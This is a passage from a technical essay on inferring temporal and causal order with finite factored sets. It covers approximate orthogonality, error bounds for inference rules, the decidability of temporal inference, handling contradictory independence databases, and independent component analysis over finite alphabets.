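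The two-bit proof still works without any loss. Since Y and V determine X, every factor in the history of X that is missing from the history of Y must be in the history of V, so X and V share it. If the factors they share have an entropy of at most δ bits, X is before Y except for at most δ bits. In the recording example, the part of X′ that is not in the history of Y is exactly E, which has an entropy of 0.286 bits.

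This definition can be much too strict, because it counts a factor's full entropy even if the factor has only a slight influence. A fair coin that affects a variable once in a billion trials still counts as a whole bit. Given that one combination is excluded, the two dice share both factors, with a total entropy of about 20 bits, although they are almost perfectly independent.

It also requires a known model, because the mutual information estimated from the data is only a lower bound on the entropy of the shared factors. To conclude that the shared entropy is small, an analyst must assume a quantitative form of faithfulness, under which large shared influences always produce visible dependence. That assumption can be risky, as near-violations of faithfulness show.

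### Distance from an exact structure

A third kind of definition measures how far the observed distribution is from one that fits a structure exactly. For a single unconditional independence, this is again mutual information, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another) from the observed distribution to the closest independent one.

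Finding the independent distribution closest to the data doesn't undo a recording error. In the data on X′ and V′, each variable equals 0 in 14% of trials, while the true figure is 10%. The closest independent distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence also has 14%. The closest by total variation is about 0.035 from the data and has about 12%.

Richardson and colleagues have published a score for whole structures. Their structures consist of mechanisms, each with a set of source variables and a set of target variables. A distribution is compatible with a structure if one can add mutually independent noise variables, one for each mechanism, so that every mechanism's sources and noise determine its targets. The noise variables play much the same role as factors.

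They score an incompatible distribution by finding the smallest total of two penalties over all ways of adding noise variables to it. One penalty measures how dependent the noise variables are on each other, and the other measures how uncertain each mechanism's targets remain when its sources and noise are known. They prove that the score is zero exactly when the distribution is compatible with the structure.

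We can model the recording example with one mechanism that produces X′, another that produces V′, and a third that computes Y from both. If we use X′ and V′ as their own noise variables, the second penalty is zero and the first equals the mutual information between X′ and V′. A theorem by Richardson and colleagues gives a lower bound of the same size, so the score is 0.037 bits. In this small structure the score is just the mutual information, but in larger ones it covers all the mechanisms at once.

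A score of zero doesn't identify the true structure. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the distribution is compatible with computing any one of X, Y and V from the other two, so the score must still be combined with a faithfulness assumption. The score is also hard to compute. Richardson and colleagues' rudimentary program works on small examples but scales poorly, and they have not proved it correct. For three yes-or-no variables and three mechanisms with at most two sources each, their general bound allows the optimization problem to have up to 2²⁷ (about 134 million) unknowns. Their lower bound on the score is much easier to compute and can rule out a structure, but it can't confirm one.

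### How errors accumulate in a proof

Even if each database entry is only slightly wrong, a proof that combines many entries may reach a badly wrong conclusion. How fast the errors grow depends on the rules of inference.

Contraction is a rule that holds for both independence and orthogonality. If X is independent of Y given W, and of Z given both Y and W, then X is independent of the pair (Y, Z) given W. The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact cost of using it:

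I(X; Y, Z | W) = I(X; Y | W) + I(X; Z | Y, W).

The errors in the two premises add up, so combining ten premises with errors of at most 0.003 bits each gives an error of at most 0.03 bits. The same equation covers two other standard rules, which infer one of the statements on the right from the statement about the pair. These rules never increase the error, because neither term on the right can be negative.

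Composition is riskier. Under this rule, if X is orthogonal to Y and to Z, it is orthogonal to the pair (Y, Z). This is valid for orthogonality because the history of the pair is the union of the two histories. Mayer also proves it for general probability spaces, and shows that pairwise structurally independent variables are therefore independent as a group. Ordinary independence doesn't obey the rule. Garrabrant and colleagues give the counterexample of the one-time pad, where the message is independent of the key and of the ciphertext separately, but the two together reveal it.

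Composition can turn small errors in approximate entries into a large error in the conclusion. Suppose the message bit is 0 in 10% of cases and the key bit in 51%. The message has no mutual information with the key and only about 0.0001 bits with the ciphertext, so both pairs would pass any reasonable threshold. Composition would then imply that the message is nearly independent of the key and ciphertext together, but together they determine the message. Their mutual information with it is 0.47 bits, more than 4,000 times the combined error in the premises. If the key is exactly fair, the premises have no error, so no multiple of their error can bound the error in the conclusion.

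Composition is safe if the analyst can bound the entropy of the shared factors, perhaps from knowing how the devices work, because the combined entropy of those factors is at most the sum of their entropies. Small mutual informations alone are not enough to make it safe. Garrabrant sees a related obstacle in logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. He expects nearly uniform distributions on four outcomes to come up often there, and these violate composition.

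### When an exact implication survives approximation

Kenig and Suciu study this question for implications between conditional independences in general. An exact implication has the form "if these mutual informations are all zero, so is that one". They say that it relaxes if the mutual information in the conclusion is always at most some fixed number λ times the sum of those in the premises. For contraction, λ is 1. Their question doesn't apply to composition, because composition isn't a valid implication for probabilities.

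Their positive results cover premises that are either functional dependencies, in which some variables determine another, or saturated independences, which mention every variable under consideration. Every implication from such premises relaxes with λ at most n²/4, where n is the number of variables, so λ is at most 25 for ten variables. If the conclusion is a functional dependency, λ is 1.

Other implications can have far worse bounds. Many follow from Shannon's inequalities, the basic rules that entropy obeys. Kenig and Suciu prove that all such implications relax, but their upper bound on λ is (2ⁿ)! for n variables, which is 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. They also show that λ must sometimes be at least 3, and the best possible bound is unknown. An analyst relying on the upper bound would need premises far more accurate than any realistic sample could provide.

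Some implications don't relax at all. Suppose that A and B are independent, that C and D are independent given A and also given B, and that B and C are independent given D. It follows that C and D are independent. Kenig and Suciu print a distribution from earlier work in which this goes wrong as soon as the premises are slightly off:

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − ε |
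| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

The first three premises hold exactly, and only the independence of B and C given D fails. For ε = 1%, the error in that premise is 0.00029 bits, while the mutual information of C and D is 0.0098 bits, 34 times as much. For ε = 0.1%, the ratio is about 350. The error in the premise shrinks like ε² and the error in the conclusion only like ε, so no fixed λ is large enough.

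Kenig and Suciu prove that every implication nevertheless relaxes "in the limit". The conclusion is always bounded by a multiple of the premises plus an extra term, and increasing the multiple can make the extra term arbitrarily small. Sufficiently accurate premises therefore still guarantee an accurate conclusion, but they may need to be much more accurate than the conclusion.

These theorems cover inferences from some independences to others. A temporal conclusion also depends on histories, which mutual information can't measure, so the theorems don't provide an error bound for the claim that X is before Y.

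### Approximate causal abstraction

Researchers on causal abstraction tolerate small errors differently. They ask when a coarse causal model, such as one about the temperature of a gas, correctly summarizes a detailed one about its particles. In the exact version, intervening on the detailed model and then summarizing the outcome must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) relaxes this requirement by measuring how far apart the two results are.

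For the two bits, only the detailed model would include the recording error. If an experimenter sets the true first bit, the coarse model predicts that the record will show the same value, which is wrong in 5% of trials. The error on this scale is therefore 5%, whereas the test of independence turns the same recording error into a correlation of 0.25 and does not recover the order at all.

The comparison requires both models and a set of interventions, while Garrabrant's method has to find the model from a distribution alone. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, causal abstraction puts each level of description in a separate model and connects the models with transformations. A factored space model contains the particles and the temperature together, so one can check directly whether their histories overlap. An approximate version would need a criterion for how much overlap is negligible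 at the coarser level.

Mayer's theory of structural independence is also exact. For further work, he suggests studying processes in continuous time and factors that depend on each other in limited ways. He also considers constraining the permitted distributions, citing Richardson and colleagues' structures as an example, but he does not suggest a graded form of structural independence.

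## Deducing which variables come first from a list of orthogonalities

Suppose every entry in the orthogonality database is correct. The remaining step is to deduce whether X comes before Y in every factored set model that fits the entries. A computer can work out and compare the histories in any one model, but infinitely many models may fit.

### Computing histories in a known model

A factor belongs to the history of X if changing that factor alone can change X. To test this, a program groups the elements of S that agree on every other factor and checks whether X varies within any group. If no factor outside a set J passes this test, changing the factors outside J one after another never changes X, so the factors in J determine X.

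Each factor takes one pass through S. Every factor has at least two parts, so a set of |S| elements has at most log₂|S| factors, and computing the whole history takes at most |S| · log₂|S| lookups. For twenty yes-or-no factors, this is about 21 million lookups, which take a fraction of a second.

Given an event E, this method fails because changing a single factor may lead outside E. Garrabrant proved a lemma that repairs it. It relies on the rectangle condition, that mixing two elements of E never leads outside E. A program can check this condition for a set C of factors by counting, because it holds exactly when

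|E| = |E_C| × |E_rest|,

where E_C and E_rest are the sets of value combinations that occur within E. The smallest nonempty sets that pass this test never overlap, and together they include every factor. They divide the factors into blocks, and within E the blocks vary freely, as single factors do in S. The history of X given E therefore consists of every block whose values can affect X within E.

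The factors in Garrabrant's three-bit model are X, V (whether X and Y agree) and W, a hidden factor with three values. Given Y = 0, six of the twelve elements remain. W alone passes the test, because it has three values, the other factors have two combinations, and 3 × 2 = 6. X alone fails, because 2 × 6 = 12, not 6. The blocks are therefore {X, V} and {W}. T depends only on W, so its history given Y = 0 is {W}.

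Trying every set of factors is slower but still feasible. There are at most |S| such sets, and checking each takes about one pass through E, so the search takes roughly |S|² steps. For twenty yes-or-no factors, that is about a trillion steps, or about twenty minutes at a billion steps per second. Maurice Queyranne's algorithm for symmetric submodular functions is much faster. It can split the factors into independent groups, and the number of evaluations it needs grows like the cube of the number of factors instead of doubling with each one.

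A program also needs to compute fewer histories than there are triples. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a variable's history is the union of the histories of its individual values. With eight outcomes, there are 3,025 ways to choose an event and split it into two nonempty parts, and the program can use the histories of these splits to answer all 71 billion questions about orthogonality in the model.

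S can be too large for any program to list. For example, a model built from a graph of ten yes-or-no variables can have 2¹⁰²³ elements. But listing S is unnecessary for the variables that are nodes of the graph, because d-separation gives their orthogonalities and the arrows give their order.

### Searching for models and searching for proofs

When the model is unknown, Garrabrant describes two methods, both of which he calls naive.

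One way to test whether the orthogonalities imply that X is before Y is to go through the models that fit them, in order of size, looking for one in which X is not before Y. Finding such a model refutes the claim, but without a limit on size, the search can never confirm it.

The other method is to search for a proof like the one for two bits. A valid proof covers models of every size, so finding one confirms the claim. If the program finds no proof, the claim may still be true, because its proof may be longer than any the program has tried or may need a rule the program lacks.

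One could run both searches side by side and stop when either succeeds. This would always produce an answer if the proof rules were complete, meaning they could prove every relation that holds in all fitting models. Garrabrant does not give a complete set of rules.

For unconditional entries, a finite check can replace part of the proof search. Each factor has a finest partition of Ω that it cannot affect, and the factor belongs to the history of X exactly when X is not a coarsening of that partition. A set of four outcomes has only 15 partitions, so a factor can influence the visible variables in at most 15 ways, however large the model is.

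In the two-bit example, X and V are listed as orthogonal, so no factor affects both. This leaves seven of the 15 possible factors. Three affect X and Y but not V, three affect V and Y but not X, and one affects nothing. Every factor that affects X therefore also affects Y, so X is before Y. V is not constant, so at least one factor affects V and Y but not X, which makes the order strict.

The same check for eight outcomes involves 4,140 partitions, which is still easy. But it can miss valid conclusions, because some combinations of these factors may not occur together in any model. It also doesn't use conditional entries, which require much more complicated reasoning.

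### The three-bit proof

Garrabrant's three-bit database has six entries. O lists X and V as orthogonal, and T as orthogonal to both X and V given Y. N lists T as not orthogonal to X or to V, and as not orthogonal to itself given Y. The proof below, where h denotes history, shows that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before T.

1. As in the two-bit proof, h(X) and h(V) lie inside h(Y). X and V together determine Y, so h(Y) is exactly the union of the two. Neither is empty, because a constant would be orthogonal to T. Hence X is strictly before Y.

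2. Take a factor b from h(X) and a factor c from h(V). Since these histories do not overlap, one can find four elements of S that differ only in b and c and show all four combinations of X and V. Suppose a set of factors contains b but not c. Take its values from the element with X = V = 0 and the remaining values from the element with X = V = 1. The result has X = 0 and V = 1. Both original elements have Y = 0 but the mixture has Y = 1, so the set fails the rectangle test given Y = 0. The other two elements show that it also fails given Y = 1. The same holds with b and c exchanged. So if a history given a value of Y contains any factor from h(Y), it contains all of them.

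3. X still varies when Y is known, and its history given Y lies inside h(Y). By step 2, it is the whole of h(Y). T is orthogonal to X given Y, so T's history given Y contains nothing from h(Y).

4. T and X are not orthogonal, so they share a factor. At some element u, changing that factor alone changes T. It must also change Y, because the factors in h(Y) cannot affect T while Y stays the same. Now hold all the factors outside h(Y) at their values in u. T then depends only on Y, and changes whenever Y does. Every factor in h(Y) can change Y by itself under some setting of the others in h(Y), so every one of them can change T. Hence h(Y) lies inside h(T).

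5. T is not determined by Y, so its history given some value of Y is not empty. By step 3, the factors in it are outside h(Y), and they belong to h(T). Hence Y is strictly before T.

Adding one bit lengthens the proof from four lines to about a page and requires a different kind of reasoning. The two-bit proof only combines and compares whole histories, while steps 2 and 4 construct particular elements of S. A program using only the rules for unions and inclusions could not reproduce those steps. Someone could add step 2 to the program as a new rule, but other databases may need further rules.

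### Whether a program can always find the answer

Garrabrant asked in 2021 whether temporal inference is decidable, meaning that some program always stops with the right answer. The question is whether a single program works for every outcome set. For any one outcome set, a program trivially exists, because there are only finitely many databases and temporal claims. It can look up the correct answers in a finite table, even if nobody knows what the table contains.

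A computable bound on model size would be enough if every larger model had the same temporal relations as some model within the bound. A program could then check every model up to that size, and finding no counterexample would confirm the claim.

In January 2023, Mayer wrote in the LessWrong discussion *using finite factored sets for causal representation* that he was writing up a proof that finite temporal inference is decidable, and would probably work on efficient inference next. Neither result seems to have appeared in print. The posts he has listed since mainly extend the theory to infinite spaces, and his 2025 paper leaves causal discovery to future work. That paper cites his 2023 bachelor's thesis, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships*, which could contain a version of the proof.

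A similar problem about ordinary probabilities gives some reason for pessimism. The conditional independence implication problem is to decide whether a list of conditional independences implies another. *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) explains that this is decidable if each variable has a limited number of values, because the question can be written as a formula about finitely many probabilities. Without a limit, a program can search ever larger distributions for a counterexample, but this search can only refute an implication. Cheuk Ting Li, and independently Kühne and Yashfe, proved that no program can decide the unlimited problem.

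In *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (2021), Li shows that the problem remains undecidable even when one variable can take at most two values. More surprisingly, *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024) shows that no program can always tell whether two causal graphs that must both fit the same distribution jointly imply a given independence. With only one graph, d-separation quickly finds all the independences that the graph implies.

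These results do not carry over to factored sets, because orthogonality satisfies stricter rules than independence. The 2024 proof uses uniformly distributed variables of equal size, some of which are functions of others. Such variables can still be pairwise independent, as two fair coins and their exclusive-or are. In a factored set, a function of X and Y that is orthogonal to both must be constant, so encodings that depend on this kind of independence fail. This removes a reason to expect undecidability, but it doesn't prove that temporal inference is decidable.

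### A bound on model size

No published paper seems to state a bound on model size, but one follows from Garrabrant's lemmas. If X is not before Y in some large model that fits the database, we can shrink that model in two stages so that it still fits the database and X is still not before Y.

The first stage reduces the number of factors. Suppose the database and the claim together involve r histories, counting a separate history for each value of a condition. If two factors belong to the same subset of these r histories, we can merge them into a single factor with more values without changing any overlaps or inclusions among the histories. Each factor is either in or out of each history, so at most 2ʳ factors remain.

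The second stage removes values from the factors. If a set of factors determined a variable and passed the rectangle test before, it still does both afterwards, so histories can shrink but never grow. Every entry in O therefore remains true.

Entries in N need more care, because shrinking histories might make two variables orthogonal. Each side of the equation in the fundamental theorem is a polynomial in the factors' probabilities, and each of its terms is the product of the probabilities of two elements of S. If X and Y are not orthogonal given Z, Garrabrant's proof shows that at least one term does not cancel for some values of the variables. That term involves at most two values of each factor. As long as we keep those factor values, the term still does not cancel, so X and Y remain non-orthogonal given Z.

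If N has m entries, they require at most 2m values of each factor. We also keep two elements that differ in a single factor and show that X depends on it although Y does not. This adds at most two values per factor. The smaller model still fits the database, X is still not before Y in it, and it has at most

(2m + 2)^(2ʳ)

elements. A program can compute this number from the database, so temporal inference is decidable. Claims that X is strictly before Y need a larger bound of the same kind, because a counterexample may consist of two equal histories, and we then have to keep evidence for every factor in them.

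The bound is far too large to use. For the claim that X is before Y in the two-bit example, m is 1 and r is 3, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 elements. The number of functions from a set of that size to the four outcomes has 39,457 digits. For the claim that Y is before T in the three-bit example, m is 3 and r is 8, which gives 8²⁵⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²³¹ elements. Garrabrant's model has twelve elements. Much better bounds may well exist, since the argument is not optimized to keep the bound small, but efficient inference remains an open problem.

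### When the database contradicts itself

So far, we have assumed that every entry in the database is correct. In practice, sampling error, recording errors and coincidences can add false entries, and sometimes no model fits the resulting database. Garrabrant calls such a database inconsistent. A temporal claim follows from a database if it holds in every model that fits, so when no model fits, every temporal claim and its opposite follow vacuously.

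Three variables are enough to show this. With two fair coins X and Y, an analyst may record that V is orthogonal to each coin and is not constant. The two-bit proof then shows that X is strictly before Y, and the same proof with X and Y exchanged shows that Y is strictly before X. Each deduction is valid, so an analyst who ran only one of them would not notice the contradiction.

The two search methods also respond differently. A model search without a size limit never finds a model that fits, so it runs forever. A proof search may quickly prove whatever the analyst asks it to. It therefore makes sense to look for at least one fitting model before trusting any proof. A quicker check is to apply the general rules of orthogonality, such as composition, to the entries in O and see whether the result conflicts with N. In this example, composition implies that V is constant, which contradicts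 the entry in N. It is an open question whether these rules detect every contradiction.

Deleting entries can restore consistency, but there may be several ways to do it, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one. If the analyst has entered all three pairs of X, Y and V as orthogonal, a model can keep any one pair, and each choice puts a different variable last.

### Weighing the entries

Researchers who study causal graphs have the same problem and treat it as an optimization problem. Antti Hyttinen, Frederick Eberhardt and Matti Järvisalo (2014), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, give every test result a weight and look for the graph that minimizes the total weight of the results it violates. They write the rules of d-connection in a logical language called answer set programming, and a general-purpose solver finds the best graph without listing every possible graph. Their method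 allows feedback loops and hidden common causes.

They compare several ways of choosing the weights. The simplest gives every result the same weight. Another treats all dependences as certain and violates as few independences as possible, since a test that rejects independence is usually more informative than one that does not. A third uses the logarithm of the odds, given the data, that the variables are independent. The method was more accurate than earlier ones based on independence tests, but it could handle only about seven observed variables.

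Sara Magliacane, Tom Claassen and Joris Mooij (2016) made the search much faster in *Ancestral Causal Inference* by searching only for which variables are ancestors of which, not for individual arrows. They also score each claim by taking the lowest possible loss if the claim is false and subtracting the lowest possible loss if it is true. Both ideas suit factored sets, where "before" generalizes ancestry.

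The two-bit example is small enough to do by hand. In the sample of 1,000 trials, the Bayesian comparison favored independence of X and V by 8.4 to 1, so the weight of that entry is ln 8.4 ≈ 2.1. The same comparison gives a weight of about 132 to the dependence of X and Y, and the same to that of Y and V. With four possible outcomes, there are only four patterns of orthogonality to consider:

| Orthogonal pair | Entries the pattern violates | Cost |
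|---|---|---|
| X and V | none | 0 |
| none | independence of X and V | 2.1 |
| X and Y | independence of X and V, dependence of X and Y | about 134 |
| Y and V | independence of X and V, dependence of Y and V | about 134 |

X is strictly before Y throughout the first pattern. Among patterns where this claim is false, the one with the lowest penalty has no orthogonal pair, which gives the claim a score of 2.1. This is weak support, which seems right because an equivalence test on the same sample could not establish that X and V were nearly independent. With fair coins and three equally weighted independences, three patterns tie for the lowest penalty, and the claim that X is strictly before Y scores zero. The contradictory database therefore supports no conclusion about the order under this scoring, whereas the strict definition would make every conclusion follow from it.

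Nobody seems to have built such a system for factored sets. It would need a practical limit on model size, because the proven bound is useless for search. With sixteen elements and eight outcomes, there are 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, functions from S to Ω. A solver could avoid listing them by representing the choice with 128 yes-or-no unknowns, one for each pairing of an element with an outcome. It would also need an efficient encoding of the rectangle condition, which concerns combinations of elements rather than paths through a graph. The scores would be provisional under any size limit, because a larger model might violate less.

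One could instead follow Magliacane and colleagues and let the unknowns represent histories directly, without constructing S. The solver would enforce known rules, such as the rule for unions and the lemma from the three-bit proof. This should be faster, but unless someone finds a complete set of rules, the solver might return a pattern that no factored set can produce.

Another problem is that adding up the weights treats the tests as separate evidence, although they share the same data. With eight outcomes, one unusual count can shift thousands of tests at once, and the solver will then include the same chance error in its total thousands of times.

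## Fitting a factorization directly to the observed distribution

An analyst can skip the tests and the orthogonality database and fit candidate structures directly to the observed frequencies. For each structure, the analyst finds which of the distributions it permits is closest to those frequencies. The analyst then chooses the structure that fits best after a penalty for its number of parameters. This counts each trial once, instead of counting the same chance error in thousands of tests. The result is a particular factored set whose histories give an order of the variables, although other models that fit the data may give a different order.

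The simplest version allows no hidden structure, so the candidates are the factorizations of the outcome set Ω. The task is to relabel the outcomes so that the coordinates of the new labels are as independent as possible. This is called independent component analysis over a finite alphabet, or factorial coding. *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (Painsky, Rosset and Feder, 2015) traces the problem to Horace Barlow, who argued in 1989 that a good representation of data removes redundancy.

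### Scoring a factorization

For a given factorization, the best-fitting distribution gives each factor its observed frequencies and multiplies them together. With factors B₁ to Bₖ and H for entropy, the misfit is

C = H(B₁) + … + H(Bₖ) − H(Ω).

This quantity, called total correlation, is never negative and is zero exactly when the factors are independent. For two factors it equals their mutual information. Multiplied by the number of trials, it measures in bits how much worse the factorization fits the data than the unrestricted model, which can match any frequencies. H(Ω) is the same for every factorization, so minimizing C means minimizing the sum of the factors' entropies.

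In the two-bit example, X and V each have an entropy of 0.469 bits, Y has 0.680 bits, and the joint entropy is 0.938 bits.

| Factors | Sum of entropies | C | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and V | 0.938 | 0 | 2 |
| X and Y | 1.149 | 0.211 | 2 |
| Y and V | 1.149 | 0.211 | 2 |
| One factor listing all outcomes | 0.938 | 0 | 3 |

The single-factor model always fits perfectly, so another model can score higher only if the score includes a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard choice, penalizes each parameter by half the base-2 logarithm of the number of trials. In the earlier sample of 1,000 trials, treating X and V as independent worsens the fit by 1.3 bits but reduces the penalty by 5.0 bits. The net gain of 3.7 bits corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 for independence, close to the 8.4 to 1 from the full Bayesian comparison.

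The Akaike information criterion penalizes each parameter by 1.44 bits, regardless of sample size. When X and V are independent, it wrongly selects the single-factor model about 16% of the time, even in very large samples. With BIC, the error rate is below 1% at 1,000 trials and falls further as the sample grows.

A penalty on the number of parameters also favors fine factorizations over coarse ones when both fit the distribution. For example, 15 factorizations fit four coins with unrelated biases. The one with a factor for each coin has four parameters, while grouping the coins into two pairs takes six and using a single factor takes fifteen.

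Penalized fitting still relies on something like faithfulness, because it treats an independence as structural whenever doing so reduces the number of parameters. Coincidental independences can therefore lead to the wrong factorization or, as with two fair coins, to ties between factorizations.

### A product test for four outcomes

Write the four probabilities in increasing order, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄. In some order, the independence equations for the three pairs of X, Y and V then become:

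- p₁p₄ = p₂p₃
- p₁p₃ = p₂p₄
- p₁p₂ = p₃p₄

If all the probabilities are positive, p₁p₃ = p₂p₄ requires p₁ = p₂ and p₃ = p₄, and p₁p₂ = p₃p₄ requires all four to be equal. In both cases, p₁p₄ = p₂p₃ also holds. So some two-factor model fits exactly if and only if the largest probability times the smallest equals the product of the middle two. The example meets this condition because 81% × 1% = 9% × 9%.

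When the test fails, the same pairing gives the best approximate factorization. Of the three variables that split the four outcomes into two pairs, the one that groups the rarest outcome with the most common has the highest entropy, so leaving it out minimizes the sum. Here that variable is Y, which is 0 for both 00 and 10. Barring ties, Y is the variable computed from the other two, so both come strictly before Y in the chosen model.

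This shortcut doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, because comparing the two products in a sample means estimating the odds ratio of X and V.

### Undoing exclusive-or mixtures

With more outcomes, there are too many factorizations to try them all, so a method must restrict the search or find shortcuts. Arie Yeredor studied the case where each recorded bit is the exclusive-or of some hidden independent bits, called sources. He assumed that the recorded bits together determine all the sources. The exclusive-or of two independent bits has at least as much entropy as either bit, so his method looks for exclusive-or combinations of the recorded bits with low entropy, which are likely to be the sources. His algorithm AMERICA takes on the order of d² · 2ᵈ steps for d bits. A faster version, MEXICO, takes about 2ᵈ steps under restrictive assumptions about the mixture.

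Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2018), in *Linear Independent Component Analysis over Finite Fields*, give a simpler algorithm, GLICA, that doesn't assume the sources are exactly independent:

1. Compute the entropy of the exclusive-or of every nonempty set of recorded bits.
2. Sort these combinations from lowest entropy to highest.
3. Go down the list and keep each combination, unless it is the exclusive-or of some already kept.
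4. Stop after keeping d combinations.

For the two bits, the sorted list is X, V, Y, and the algorithm stops after keeping X and V. It takes about d · 2ᵈ steps. Although the method is greedy, no other exclusive-or relabeling has a lower score on the same frequencies, for the same reason that repeatedly adding the shortest link between unconnected parts of a network gives the shortest connected network.

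In one test, Painsky and colleagues mixed independent bits that each took one value 40% of the time and the other 60%, and drew 10,000 samples. GLICA and AMERICA both recovered the sources for up to 12 bits, but beyond that GLICA's recovery was imperfect. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this, because each source has an entropy of about 0.97 bits and nearly all other combinations should be above 0.99. In a data compression test with 20 sources of varying bias, also with 10,000 samples, GLICA separated the sources in 453 seconds. A version that works on two blocks of bits at a time and reshuffles the bits between rounds took 25 seconds but was somewhat less accurate. They also tested six components with up to seven values each, which allows up to 117,649 possible outcomes.

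The restriction to exclusive-or is severe. It allows all three nontrivial factorizations of four outcomes, but only 28 of the 840 factorizations of eight outcomes into two-valued factors, and only 840 of about 54 billion for sixteen outcomes. It also requires someone to label the outcomes with suitable bits beforehand, and much of the reason for using factored sets was to avoid choosing variables in advance.

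### Arbitrary relabelings

If an exact factorization into two-valued factors exists, the 2015 paper by Painsky and colleagues shows how to find it from the sorted probabilities alone. Suppose three factors have less likely values with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. The eight outcomes then have these probabilities:

0.8%, 1.2%, 3.2%, 4.8%, 7.2%, 10.8%, 28.8%, 43.2%.

1. The rarest outcome has the less likely value of every factor. The next rarest differs only in the most evenly balanced factor, whose smaller probability is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.2) = 40%.
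2. By the same reasoning, the next outcome gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 3.2) = 20%.
3. Changing both of these factors should give 1.2% × 3.2% / 0.8% = 4.8%. This is on the list, so the algorithm crosses it off.
4. The smallest remaining probability, 7.2%, must come from changing the last factor, which gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 7.2) = 10%. The other three probabilities then match too.

For n factors, this takes about n · 2ⁿ operations, including the sorting. For two factors, step 3 is the product test. Every calculation uses the rarest outcome, which appears only about 8 times in 1,000 trials and may not be the rarest in the sample. Painsky and colleagues warn that the method is not robust on estimated probabilities.

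A slower method needs no exact factorization. It writes the less likely value of each factor as 0. If one outcome's label has a 0 everywhere another's does, and at least one more, the first outcome cannot be more probable than the second in an optimal labeling, because swapping their labels would lower the score. This leaves 8 of the 840 candidates for eight outcomes and 70,016 of the 54 billion for sixteen, but about 10¹⁷ for thirty-two. A search can discard whole groups of these by bounding their best possible score, though it is hard to predict how long the search will take.

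For larger problems, they approximate the entropy curve by k straight segments. If we guess which segment each factor's probability falls on, the approximate score becomes a weighted sum of the outcome probabilities, and sorting finds the best labeling. Trying every guess takes on the order of nᵏ · 2ⁿ steps. An experiment with ten factors (1,024 outcomes) took a few seconds. For the character frequencies in about 183 million words from the *New York Times*, the method found an eight-bit code with a C of 0.024 bits, compared with 0.70 for standard ASCII. For factors with four values, they used a heuristic search from 1,000 random starting points, which worked well for a few factors and less well for more.

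An even simpler method is to sort the outcomes by probability and label them in binary order. *Large Alphabet Source Coding using Independent Component Analysis* (Painsky, Rosset and Feder, 2016) proves that if all distributions on a large outcome set are equally likely, the average C after sorting is less than about 0.016 bits. Without relabeling, it is about 0.61 bits. Some distributions remain far from independent under every labeling. For example, if one of 1,024 outcomes has probability 2/3 and the rest are equally likely, the lowest possible C is about 2.2 bits.

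The average is useful for data compression but a problem for inference. A random distribution on 1,024 outcomes has no independent factors, yet sorting the outcomes produces ten bits that look almost independent. The unrestricted model has 1,013 more parameters than the model with ten independent bits, so BIC would wrongly prefer the ten-bit model until the sample exceeded half a million trials. A low score is therefore weak evidence of structure when the analyst chose the labels to make it low.

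No faster relabeling algorithm for finite alphabets seems to have appeared since 2025. For mixtures of real-valued variables, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove in *Beyond independent component analysis* that the components can be recovered without full independence, as long as knowing one component doesn't change the expected value of another. In their simulations, enforcing full independence sometimes made the estimates worse. For two-valued components, however, this weaker condition is the same as pairwise independence.

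### Fitting models with hidden structure

In a model with hidden structure, the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the elements of S that map to it. The best parameters usually have no formula, so a program starts from a guess and improves it step by step. One common method, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating the hidden values from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those estimates.

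Such a program can stop at the wrong solution. For example, in the model where an error E affects the recording of the first bit, a program that starts with X, V and E all fair never moves, because changing any one of them alone leaves all four outcomes equally likely. From other starting points, it may reach the correct solution, with a 5% error rate, or another that fits equally well, with a 95% error rate and the values of X and V reversed. The usual remedy is to start from many random points and keep the best result, which helps avoid poor solutions but can't identify the correct one among solutions that fit equally well.

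Entirely different models can also tie. Each of these produces the probabilities 1%, 9%, 81% and 9% exactly:

| Model | Parameters | Order of X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and V are factors | 2 | X strictly before Y |
| Y comes first, and two further factors set X | 3 | Y strictly before X |
| A shared switch and one further factor for each bit | 3 | Neither before the other |
| One factor lists all outcomes | 3 | Same history |

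In the model with a switch, the switch forces the outcome 10 with probability 80%. Otherwise X is a fair coin and Y is independently 0 with probability 10%. No amount of data on these two bits can distinguish the four models by fit alone. Only the parameter count favors the model in which X comes strictly before Y.

Counting data show a similar ambiguity. The roll of a fair die numbered 0 to 5 could be the sum of a fair coin worth 0 or 1 and an independent draw from 0, 2 and 4, each equally likely. It could also be the sum of a fair coin worth 0 or 3 and an independent draw from 0, 1 and 2, again equally likely. *On Factorizing Aggregate Counting Distributions into Independent Latent Processes* (2026) proves that such decompositions can differ even in total entropy when every part has been split as far as possible.

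### Inferring order from dimension

Some models with hidden structure restrict the observed distribution without making any variables independent. Garrabrant suggests using these restrictions to infer time. A model with n two-valued factors has n free parameters, while the distributions on Ω form a space of |Ω| − 1 dimensions. If |Ω| is greater than n + 1, the distributions the model can produce form a lower-dimensional surface in that space, and an observed distribution on that surface is evidence for the model. He expects that if Ω is much smaller than S and the function from S to Ω is random, only trivial cases of orthogonality will probably exist.

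Suppose, for example, that an instrument records which of three coins, A, B and C, differs from the other two, if any. If A is the odd one out, the instrument also records how A landed. Distributions over the five possible outcomes have four dimensions, but the coins have only three parameters. No two varying functions of the outcome are orthogonal, even under conditioning, because the outcomes "all match", "B is odd" and "C is odd" each leave every coin's value unknown.

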